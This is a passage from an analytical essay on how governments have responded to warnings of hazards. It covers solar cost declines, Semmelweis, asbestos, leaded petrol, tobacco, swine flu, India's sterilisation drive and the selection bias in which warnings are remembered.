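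Governments formally accepted the warning in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which committed them to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" and included its own version of the Rio Declaration's precautionary principle. Rich countries agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States refused a binding limit. Some politicians still doubted the science, but the cost of the remedy was becoming the more important objection. Unlike DuPont before the Montreal Protocol, coal and oil companies had no substitute they hoped to sell.

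Governments did have partial remedies, such as nuclear power. After the 1973 oil shock, France began building reactors quickly, for energy security rather than the climate, and by 1990 they supplied about three quarters of its electricity. So at least one rich country could afford low-carbon electricity, although reactors did not cut emissions from petrol cars and left long-lived waste. In the United States, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made nuclear power the lowest energy priority.

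### How solar panels became cheap

In the mid-1970s, solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in today's money. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers were selling them for roughly 10 cents a watt. They sold some at a loss because the industry had built too many factories, so the drop in price exaggerates the drop in cost, which was still enormous.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik looked for the causes in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They built a model of what goes into a module, such as the silicon, the other materials and the running of the factory. In simplified form:

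cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ (watts per square metre × share of output that is usable)

For example, if a square metre costs $150 to make and produces 100 watts, and every module works, the cost is $1.50 a watt. Better cells that produce 150 watts from the same area reduce the cost to $1 a watt. In reality all the quantities changed at once, so Kavlak and her colleagues used the model to estimate how much each contributed to the fall in cost. They then judged whether each improvement came mainly from research, larger factories or experience on the production line.

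Solar module costs fell by about 97 percent between 1980 and 2012. Among engineering changes, improved module efficiency contributed the most, almost a quarter of the fall. Public and private research together accounted for more than half of the fall, larger factories for about a fifth, and experience on the production line for less than a tenth. After 2001, larger factories became nearly as important as research.

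They also estimated that policies that created markets for solar power accounted for about 60 percent of the fall. This overlaps with the share for research, because companies paid for a good deal of research to sell to those markets. Governments began supporting solar power long before it was cheap. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies then built large factories to meet the demand.

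The 60 percent figure is a careful estimate, but it depends on judgements about why companies did their research and whether they would have built large factories without subsidised customers. The study also ends in 2012, before much of the recent fall in prices.

Costs have kept falling since. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 percent less than in 2010. Solar plants produce nothing at night, so battery prices matter too. BloombergNEF's 2025 survey found that lithium-ion battery packs cost an average of $108 per kilowatt-hour, and those for storing electricity on the grid averaged $70. In 2010, battery packs cost well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour. Early buyers of phones, laptops and electric cars paid for much of the improvement in batteries, though few of them were trying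 to make the power grid cheaper.

### The argument for research first

If a government had ordered power companies to install solar panels in 1980, their customers would have paid a great deal for very little electricity. Even Germany's later solar subsidies were expensive. Economists at RWI, a German research institute, estimated in 2009 that the subsidies cost about €716 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, dozens of times the price of a European permit to emit a tonne. The economists thought the money would have been better spent on research.

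Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made a more general case for waiting in *Nature* in 1996. They argued that the world could reach a given concentration of carbon dioxide more cheaply by making modest emissions cuts at first and steeper ones later. Companies could replace power stations as they wore out instead of scrapping them early. Technology would improve, and money not spent today could earn a return.

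If avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 now and will cost $50 in 20 years, a government earning a 5 percent return has to set aside only about $19 today to pay the later bill. It could avoid about five tonnes later for the price of one now. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a 20-year delay often makes little difference to the eventual concentration, though the planet will be warmer in the meantime.

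This is a serious argument, and Wigley and his colleagues said explicitly that it was not a case for doing nothing. They wanted investment in research. William Nordhaus, who wrote about energy use for the 1983 committee, favoured a carbon tax that started low and rose over time. Such a tax gives companies some reason from the start to develop clean technology.

However, the calculation assumes that the cost will fall to $50 even if nobody buys the technology. It might not fall that far without buyers if costs fall with experience, as in Dugoua's model of the ozone treaty. Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai showed in 2000 that the prospect of better technology is a reason to postpone some emissions cuts if knowledge comes from research, but can favor either earlier or later cuts if knowledge comes from making and using the technology.

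Kavlak and her colleagues found that both research and larger markets mattered for solar power, and that the balance changed over time. Governments probably should have started with research and small purchases, then built large markets once the technology had improved. Most did not do this in the 1980s. The Reagan administration cut the budget for solar research sharply, and public spending on energy research in rich countries fell for most of the next two decades. Cutting research was a poor response if governments were delaying action because they lacked a remedy.

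### What could an earlier start have achieved?

A rough calculation can suggest, though not prove, what larger solar programmes could have achieved in the 1980s. The price of solar modules has tended to fall by about 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. Suppose the world had made one megawatt of modules, at $100 a watt in today's money, and governments paid for ten more doublings. The first would cost at most $100 million. Each later doubling would require twice as many modules at four fifths of the price, so it would cost 1.6 times as much as the one before. All ten would cost about $18 billion, and the price would fall to about $11 a watt.

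That is small compared with the $88 billion, in 1979 dollars, that Carter planned to spend on synthetic fuels. But $11 a watt is still far too expensive for ordinary power stations. The next ten doublings would bring the price down to a little over $1 a watt, but would cost about 110 times as much as the first ten. Buyers would get some of this back as electricity. Even so, one rich country could have afforded the first ten doublings, but the next ten would have needed many countries or many more years.

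The calculation also assumes that making more modules causes the price to fall. Nordhaus has warned that this kind of estimate tends to exaggerate the effect. If output grows by 30 percent a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years, so a price that falls 20 percent per doubling falls about 8 percent a year. A price that fell 8 percent a year for reasons unrelated to output would produce the same record. Some of the actual reasons were unrelated to solar output. For years solar companies used leftover silicon from the electronics industry, which had learned to purify it for computer chips. More orders for solar panels in 1980 would not have sped up that work much.

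Starting ten years earlier might have brought cheap solar power forward by about ten years if all the progress had come from making more modules, but would have achieved almost nothing if it had all come from elsewhere. The work of Kavlak and her colleagues makes the second case very unlikely, but their 60 percent figure does not mean that an earlier start would have gained six years, because it describes the causes of a fall in cost that happened when the electronics industry and Chinese manufacturing had reached a particular stage.

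Governments' options for an earlier start also depended on the date. In 1965 solar cells mainly powered satellites, and governments could usefully have bought little except research. By 1979 engineers were making panels for use on the ground, and governments could have bought enough of them to learn whether the price would keep falling. If it had not, they would have lost a few billion dollars and had a better reason to invest in nuclear power or something else.

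## Did warnings fare better when a remedy was already at hand?

Effective action on the four warnings in the table took decades, even though each had at least a partial remedy at the time or soon afterwards. Governments that heard the early climate warnings could truthfully reply that nobody had a cheap substitute for fossil fuels, but the slow response to the warnings in the table suggests that the lack of a remedy was not the main thing holding them back.

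| Hazard | Warning | Remedy available | Effective action | Reason given for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childbed fever | 1847, Vienna | Washing hands in a chlorine solution | 1870s and 1880s, when maternity hospitals took up antiseptic methods | The fall in deaths might be chance |
| Asbestos | 1898, British factory inspectors | Dust extraction by 1906; substitutes for most uses by the 1970s | Bans in Britain (1998) and the European Union (1999), after weak dust rules in 1931 | Factories had already reduced the dust; asbestos was irreplaceable |
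| Leaded petrol | 1925, US conference | Alcohol as an additive | US phase-down from the 1970s; nearly all countries lead-free by 2012 | Nobody had proved harm to the public |
| Cigarettes | 1950, studies in Britain and the US | Not smoking, encouraged by taxes and limits on advertising | US warning labels in 1966 and a broadcast advertising ban in 1971, with stronger rules much later | Statistics cannot prove a cause |

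The last column gives the reasons people offered in public, which were not always the reasons they had.

### Hand washing in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, one for training doctors and one for training midwives. Far more mothers died of childbed fever, an infection after birth, in the doctors' clinic. In March 1847 a pathologist at the hospital died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician, noticed that the damage in the pathologist's body resembled that in the dead mothers. He concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room to the women they examined, and in mid-May he made the doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

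According to Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909), 459 of the 4,010 women in the doctors' clinic died in 1846, or 11.4 percent. In 1848, the first full year of hand washing, 45 of 3,556 died, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as in the midwives' clinic.

Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, looked for other explanations. The hospital had sometimes moved sick women to other wards, where the clinic did not count their deaths. But hiding a death rate as high as that of 1846 would have required moving about 360 dying women in 1848, which Stang and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also found that mortality had dropped to 4.9 percent in the winter before hand washing began, while an assistant who rarely did autopsies was in charge. It jumped to 18.3 percent in April 1847, after Semmelweis returned,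 a pattern that supports his theory.

Most professors in Europe still rejected hand washing, and some of their doubts were reasonable given what they had seen. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, explain that a supporter of Semmelweis published results for only the last seven months of 1847, when 3 percent of the mothers died. Doctors had not yet learned to wash between patients, and carried infection from a woman with a diseased womb to others in the ward. A mistake in the number of births also made the death rate before hand washing look like 5.6 percent, when it was probably 7.8 percent. To Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, a fall from 5.6 to 3 percent looked like natural variation. Semmelweis did not publish the much better figures for 1848 until 1861.

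Doctors also had less creditable reasons to reject the result. Accepting it would have meant admitting that they had killed thousands of their patients and that midwives were safer. Lynøe and colleagues contrast this with the reception of Joseph Lister, who reported on antiseptic surgery in 1870. Lister had only 75 patients, but he treated the air above the wound and so did not seem to blame the surgeon's hands. Louis Pasteur had also published his work on germs by then. They say that surgeons accepted Lister's method rapidly, which slightly overstates it, since many in London and the United States held out for a decade or more. Still, the comparison suggests that people find a remedy harder to accept when it implies that they are to blame.

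Many clinicians adopted hand washing while rejecting Semmelweis's explanation for it. Mortality in his old clinic averaged about 3.6 percent from 1848 to 1859, according to figures in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*. That was far below the old rate but nearly three times the rate in 1848, and mortality reached 9.1 percent in 1854. The clinic still required hand washing, at least in principle, but staff who doubted that their hands were dangerous had little reason to wash them carefully.

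Hospitals made lasting progress once germ theory had given doctors a reason to be careful. McRae reported in *Antiseptic Midwifery* (1889) that the death rate at the New York Maternity Hospital fell from an average of 4.17 percent in the nine years before October 1883 to 1.01 percent in 1884–88. Progress was slower outside hospitals. The physician Robert Boxall told the Harveian Society in 1897 that the overall death rate from childbirth in England and Wales had hardly changed in 50 years.

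### A century of asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly dangerous to health. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, in 1906 a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and included designs for equipment to capture the dust at its source. These designs were a partial remedy, and they came eight years after the first warning.

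A British inquiry into industrial diseases left asbestos off its list in the same year. One of its witnesses, Dr Montague Murray, had treated an asbestos worker who said that the other nine people in his workroom had all died at about 30. But Murray also told the inquiry that, from what he heard, factories now took considerable trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely, and nobody checked either his claim or the worker's.

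The government finally commissioned a survey in the late 1920s. It found the lung disease asbestosis in a quarter of the 363 workers examined, and in 66 percent of those with at least 20 years' service. The survey led to the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931. These applied only to parts of manufacturing and did not cover the people who installed asbestos, who often breathed in more of it. The authorities brought two prosecutions over the next 37 years.

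Gee and Greenberg think one argument caused much of the harm. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, so the people falling ill today breathed in the dust decades ago. A company can always reply that its factory is cleaner now, and it would take another 20 years or more to show that the cleaner factory is still dangerous. By then the factory may be cleaner again, so the argument could be repeated indefinitely, even by someone honest, as Murray probably was.

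Substitutes for asbestos took longer to arrive than dust extraction, but they did not end the delay. Many American oil refineries used mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s and 1950s, and most uses of asbestos had a substitute by the 1970s. Yet in 1967 the *Lancet*, a medical journal, called asbestos "often irreplaceable", with little evidence. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes partly on industry cartels and partly on the low price of asbestos, which left out the cost of the diseases it caused. The low price of CFCs had similarly held back their substitutes.

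Asbestos insulated boilers and protected buildings from fire, so a complete ban in 1898 might have led to deaths. That is a good argument against an immediate ban, but not against ventilation. By the 1960s, when researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal, the argument against a ban was much weaker. A study for Greenpeace in the Netherlands estimated that banning asbestos there in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims. Because a campaign group commissioned the study, the figure calls for some caution, but even if the true number were a quarter of that, the delay would still have done terrible harm.

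### Leaded petrol and Kehoe's rule

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", faulty combustion that limited the power of cars. Ethyl alcohol had much the same effect, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*. But an engine needed far more alcohol than tetraethyl lead, which worked at less than a teaspoonful per gallon. General Motors could also control the lead additive through patents, while anyone could distil alcohol.

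In 1924 several workers who made the lead additive for petrol went mad and died. New York City soon banned leaded petrol, for more than three years, and in 1925 producers stopped making it for over nine months. That May the Surgeon General called a meeting of companies, scientists and labour representatives, recorded in the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Critics such as Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial poisons, warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison the public.

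Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the industry, replied that the companies would withdraw the additive if anyone showed it was dangerous, but that they should not have to give up something so useful because of opinions. This became known as Kehoe's rule, or the "show me the data" paradigm, under which a company may keep selling a product until its opponents prove it harmful.

The rule has some merit, because if an allegation were enough to stop a product, competitors and cranks could stop almost any product. Kehoe also named a condition under which the companies would give way, as DuPont later did for CFCs. But the rule works only if someone with no stake in the answer can look for the proof. Critics of leaded petrol would have needed years of blood tests, access to exposed workers and a good laboratory. They had almost none of these, though the industry had them all.

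A committee of seven experts appointed by the United States Public Health Service studied garage workers and drivers for some months and found no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol. But it knew that a short study could miss slow poisoning, and asked for public money to continue the research under the Surgeon General. The money never came, and the companies paid for the research instead, much of it in Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The European Environment Agency reports that almost no independent research took place for several decades. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, adds that as leaded petrol became more profitable, industry financed scientists willing to support it.

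The government failed to take the interim measure that might have settled the question. In remarks quoted in 1954 and reproduced by the Oxford Lead Symposium, Kehoe said the possible health hazards of leaded petrol were worth investigating but "hypothetical in character". The hazards were hypothetical largely because so few people outside the industry had investigated them.

Kehoe found lead in nearly everyone he tested, including people who lived far from cars, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. In the 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the amounts Kehoe considered normal were only typical of a polluted society. Patterson had needed extremely clean laboratories to measure the age of the Earth, and they allowed him to see how badly lead had contaminated everything else. The European Environment Agency says independent scientists found that lead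 levels in people's bodies were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

The American phase-down began in the 1970s, only partly for health reasons. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were about to install to clean up other exhaust gases, so the new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency also required cuts on health grounds, and the industry fought the rules in court and lost, as the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts. Americans' average blood lead levels then fell closely in line with the use of leaded petrol, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990). Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, remarks that removing lead from petrol took about 60 years, compared with two years to introduce it.

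Kehoe's rule is an extreme form of the evidence requirement. It demands near-certain proof of harm whatever the alternative costs, so the availability of a remedy is almost irrelevant. The rule would have kept lead on sale even if alcohol, the alternative, had been free.

### What the tobacco documents show

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study that matched 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 male patients who had other illnesses. Only two of the men with cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers was about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported similar results in the United States the same year.

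The remedy was obvious in one sense, because nobody has to smoke. But for people already addicted to nicotine, quitting was much harder than switching fuel. Governments could still discourage people from starting at little cost, apart from the loss of tax revenue that many governments had come to depend on.

In the 1950s scientists could still doubt in good faith that smoking caused lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might have genes that made them both want to smoke and prone to cancer. He took fees from the tobacco industry, but other scientists answered his suggestion on its merits. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues pointed out that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers and smoking was harmless, the hidden cause would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody could find such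 a cause. Doll and Hill had meanwhile followed a large group of British doctors and found that those who smoked more were more likely to die of lung cancer. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

The cigarette companies kept demanding proof. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s released millions of pages of their internal papers, so historians can compare their public statements with their private ones. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway use these papers to describe a deliberate strategy. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, to defend cigarettes. The next month they announced in hundreds of newspapers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson described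 the strategy more bluntly in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product".

The strategy worked because no study is ever conclusive, so a company can always ask for another. The industry also paid for a great deal of research into other causes of disease. Much of it was good science, but it helped make the cause of lung cancer seem unsettled. Frederick Seitz, the physicist who later attacked climate science for the George C. Marshall Institute, ran a $45 million research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. A scientist could work honestly in such a programme even though the programme as a whole misled people.

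A demand for more proof is therefore not enough to show bad faith. Honest doubters believe what they say. They can usually name the evidence that would change their minds, and they change them when it arrives. Klein had poor data from Semmelweis and said so. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, yet in 1994 the company's chief executive and six other tobacco executives told Congress under oath that they did not believe it was. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. Outsiders can rarely establish bad faith without internal documents, which matters when people compare AI companies with tobacco companies.

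American regulation was late and weak. After the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission wanted cigarette packets to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress instead required a label saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and prevented the states from requiring a stronger warning on the packet. Broadcast advertising of cigarettes ended in 1971, but the Food and Drug Administration did not get clear authority over cigarettes until 2009. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to under 12 percent in 2022. Together, the available measures worked quite well, but they would have saved many more lives if governments had started earlier.

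### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of such histories. The first, in 2001, contained 14 case studies of well-known hazards, which the editors chose because enough was known to judge how governments had handled them. They asked contributors when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what this cost and who paid, and what lessons followed. The second, in 2013, added cases such as leaded petrol, mercury poisoning and second-hand tobacco smoke, and some newer technologies whose risks were still in dispute. An advisory board and members of an academy of environmental health scientists helped choose the topics, and outside experts reviewed the chapters.

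The 2013 report concludes from its older health cases that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, that the businesses responsible were slow and sometimes obstructive, and that independent research was valuable. The European Environment Agency attributes delays across the cases to the novelty of the problems, poorly evaluated information, opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments, and institutions' tendency to favour the status quo and the short term. It does not list the lack of a remedy as a reason.

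That omission isn't strong evidence, because none of the four questions in the first report asked whether a remedy had existed, so authors could easily have left it out. Some of the lessons do bear on remedies. The seventh advises governments to compare a product with other ways of meeting the same need, and in its 2001 conclusions the European Environment Agency hoped for fewer "technological 'monopolies' such as asbestos and CFCs". If a society depends on one material for everything, any warning about that material will seem to have no remedy.

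The reports also have a selection problem, because nearly all of their older cases are hazards that turned out to be real and that governments were slow to control. The cases therefore can't show how often governments ignore good warnings. The editors of the first report invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but found none robust enough to include, and the second report added a separate review of false alarms. Many contributors had also taken part in the events they described, as the European Environment Agency acknowledges. Morris Greenberg, for example, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. Such people often know the details best, but they are unlikely to be lenient towards the officials who ignored them.

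### A pump handle in Soho

The four cases in the table are famous because they went badly. They show that a remedy is not enough to make people act on a warning, but they cannot show how much it helps. A fair test would take warnings from some period, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and compare those that had a remedy with those that did not. The cases also differ in kind, since Semmelweis had to persuade doctors rather than a government, while asbestos, lead and tobacco all had organised sellers who stood to lose from the remedy.

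Authorities can act very quickly when a remedy threatens nobody very much. In late August 1854 cholera broke out around Golden Square in London and killed about 500 people in ten days. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people whose deaths he first investigated had drunk from a pump in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended removing its handle, and the local authorities did so the next day.

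Snow's evidence was good but well short of proof. Most experts thought that cholera spread through bad air, and the General Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt" his theory. Robert Koch's identification of the bacterium in 1884 was the first to convince other scientists. The outbreak was already declining, so removing the pump handle probably saved fewer lives than the legend suggests.

The European Environment Agency notes that removing the Broad Street pump handle by mistake would mainly have angered and inconvenienced some citizens. Other water was available nearby, and no company had a fortune invested in the pump. The American ban on CFC sprays, four years after the first ozone warning, is a slower example. In both cases an easy remedy probably helped. It allowed the authorities to act while the science was still in dispute, and in Broad Street they could put the handle back, which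 they later did.

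## What happened when governments acted on a false alarm or chose a harmful remedy?

Removing the Broad Street pump handle would have done little harm even if John Snow had been wrong, but some mistaken precautions have been very harmful. People who want governments to respond more slowly to warnings cite many health scares that they say led to needless regulation. Sometimes the remedy itself has injured or killed people, as in the American swine flu programme of 1976 and India's sterilisation drive of the same year.

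### Eighty-eight claimed false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined cases that critics had called false alarms. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases. Most came from a few books, including one by Aaron Wildavsky, the political scientist who thought a problem needs a proposed solution.

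Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national ones, and read the journals themselves where neither existed.

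| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was one of the four false alarms. In another, the US Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 that the country should plant extra maize because it expected a fungus to ruin the harvest for a second year. The fungus returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which had given rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism that caused the cancer in rats does not seem to matter in people. American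 regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, although reviews have since found irradiated food safe to eat.

This result is embarrassing for the critics, who counted the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms. But the result is weaker evidence of how often governments overreact than it seems.

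Hansen and Tickner both set and applied the criteria, and they accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The European Environment Agency says that Hansen was also on the volume's editorial team and that the project as a whole illustrates how damaging the misuse or neglect of precaution can be. The Scientific Alliance, a British group often critical of environmental regulation, complained in a commentary published by Cambridge Network that a scare counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it. That rule is sensible for a study of regulation, but it leaves out harm from scares that regulators did not act on. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, no government withdrew the vaccine, but many British parents refused it for their children. Large studies found no such link.

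The standard for "unsettled" matters more. Proving that something is harmless is very hard, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. A baseless scare could stay in the unsettled group for decades. That group includes the sweetener cyclamate, which the European Union permits but the United States has banned since 1969. Hansen and Tickner also counted a risk as real even if it was much smaller than people had feared. They counted acid rain because it had harmed some especially sensitive forests, although most forests showed no known damage at the time.

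Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged plainly real or plainly false, 4 were false, or one in eight. If every unsettled case were also false, the figure would be 36 of 64, or more than half. Neither figure is the share of all warnings that are false, because the sample includes only cases that critics had already picked out. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real hazards that governments missed. They may be right, but their review cannot show it because they did not count missed hazards in the same way.

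### Forty million flu shots

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one thought to have caused the pandemic of 1918. One soldier died, 12 others were confirmed to have had the virus, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had caught it. The government had a remedy, a vaccine that manufacturers could grow in hens' eggs in time for the next flu season. They had never managed to produce one ahead of a pandemic.

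*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, reconstructs what followed. When the government's outside vaccine advisers met in March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody mentioned a number. David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Within days the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the projections were for a million American deaths. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

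Having a vaccine became a reason to use it. One adviser summed up the argument as "If we believe in preventive medicine we have no choice." Others saw a chance to show the country what public health could do. This resembles John Kingdon's description of people with a solution waiting for a suitable problem.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme, although the deaths proved to be a coincidence. A real problem emerged next, when doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Ford's officials stopped the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million civilians had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season.

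The first analysis found the syndrome about 11 times as common among vaccinated people as among others. Vaccinated people had about a 1 in 105,000 risk of developing it and a 1 in 2 million risk of dying from it. Among 40 million people, that means roughly 380 cases, about 350 of them caused by the vaccine, and 20 deaths. A fuller CDC study in 1979 put the excess at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner add that people filed more than 4,100 lawsuits and that the government paid $83 million in compensation, on top of the cost of the programme.

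Neustadt and Fineberg blamed experts who were too confident in theories based on very little evidence, such as the idea that pandemics arrive every 11 years, and health officials who were too eager to make politicians do the right thing. They rejected the popular explanation that Ford was playing election-year politics. Their most useful criticism was that Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject people. The government had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine because manufacturers had to order eggs within about two weeks, but it could have waited until after March to decide whether to inject anyone.

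One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed the idea on the reasonable grounds that a vaccinated person takes two weeks to become immune, and in that time flu can spread across a city and, by aeroplane, across the country.

Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was a mistake, given what people knew in 1976. A rough calculation partly supports them. The pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans. If vaccinating all 200 million people had prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved 35,000 lives. At one death per 2 million people vaccinated, the vaccine would have killed about 100. Vaccinating everybody would therefore have saved more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.3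 percent, and in March even the more sceptical advisers thought it was higher than that.

By October, however, months had passed without another outbreak anywhere in the world. The chance of a pandemic may well have fallen below 0.3 percent, but the plan included no criteria for reconsidering or stopping it. Neustadt and Fineberg suggested that Sencer could have made the injections depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Under that rule, the government would have bought the same vaccine but kept it in storage, and the vaccine would not have made 350 to 400 people ill.

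### Famine forecasts and sterilisation in India

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. A year earlier, in *Famine 1975!*, the brothers William and Paul Paddock had listed India among the countries they said American food aid could not save. All three had some reason to worry, because the world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and drought had just ruined two Indian harvests in a row.

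The population doubled, roughly as forecast, but the forecast of mass starvation was a false alarm. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people at most. New varieties helped raise India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

Ehrlich was as confident in his remedy as in his prediction of famine. He wanted governments to bring down birth rates, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. Vasectomy was quick, cheap and effective, and when an Indian minister suggested sterilising all men with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to do it. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

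In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her government then pushed sterilisation hard. Doctors sterilised about 2.7 million people in the year to March 1976 and 8.3 million the next year, nearly twice the official target. Some officials withheld wages, licences or rations from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. A commission of inquiry under a former chief justice, J.C. Shah, later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Many others accepted the operation for a payment, and nobody knows how many of the 11 million were forced.

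The warnings probably contributed to this. President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to India a little at a time in the mid-1960s while pressing it to reform farming and control population growth. The World Bank lent India money for family planning, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's determination after a visit in late 1976. The historian Matthew Connelly has argued that the international campaign for population control bears much of the responsibility.

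But India had started its family planning programme in 1952, 16 years before Ehrlich's book, and many Indian officials had worried about population independently of him. At a United Nations conference in 1974, India's delegation argued that development was the best contraceptive. Doctors sterilised about 1.4 million Indians in the year to March 1975, when the foreign warnings were already several years old. The number rose sharply only after the government had silenced its critics and Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, had made sterilisation his cause. It fell to about 0.9 million in the year after voters removed the government in March 1977.

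India's forced sterilisations most likely happened because warnings of famine made drastic measures respectable and helped attract funding for them, while the state of emergency removed the checks that courts, newspapers and elections might have provided. Other countries heard the same warnings but relied mainly on voluntary contraception, including Thailand, where the birth rate fell quickly. Even if the famine had been coming, forced sterilisation would have been a poor way to prevent it, because a vasectomy in 1976 would not have helped feed the children already born.

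### Which warnings people remember

All these histories have the same defect as evidence. People remember a warning when something dramatic follows it, usually the harm that scientists predicted. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right. If historians write about 15 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, 15 of the 19 warnings in their books will be right, or 79 percent, though the true share is 20 percent. In general,

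odds of being right in the histories = true odds × (chance that a right warning is remembered ÷ chance that a wrong one is remembered)

Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are right, and a right warning has a 75 percent chance of being remembered while a wrong one has a 5 percent chance. On average, the history books will then include 15 right warnings and 4 wrong ones. Nobody knows how much more likely right warnings really are to be remembered, so we can't use famous cases such as asbestos and tobacco to work out what share of all warnings are right. Critics who collect health scares have the opposite bias. If they pick out 40 of the 80 wrong warnings and mistakenly include 2 of the right ones, 95 percent of their list will be false alarms.

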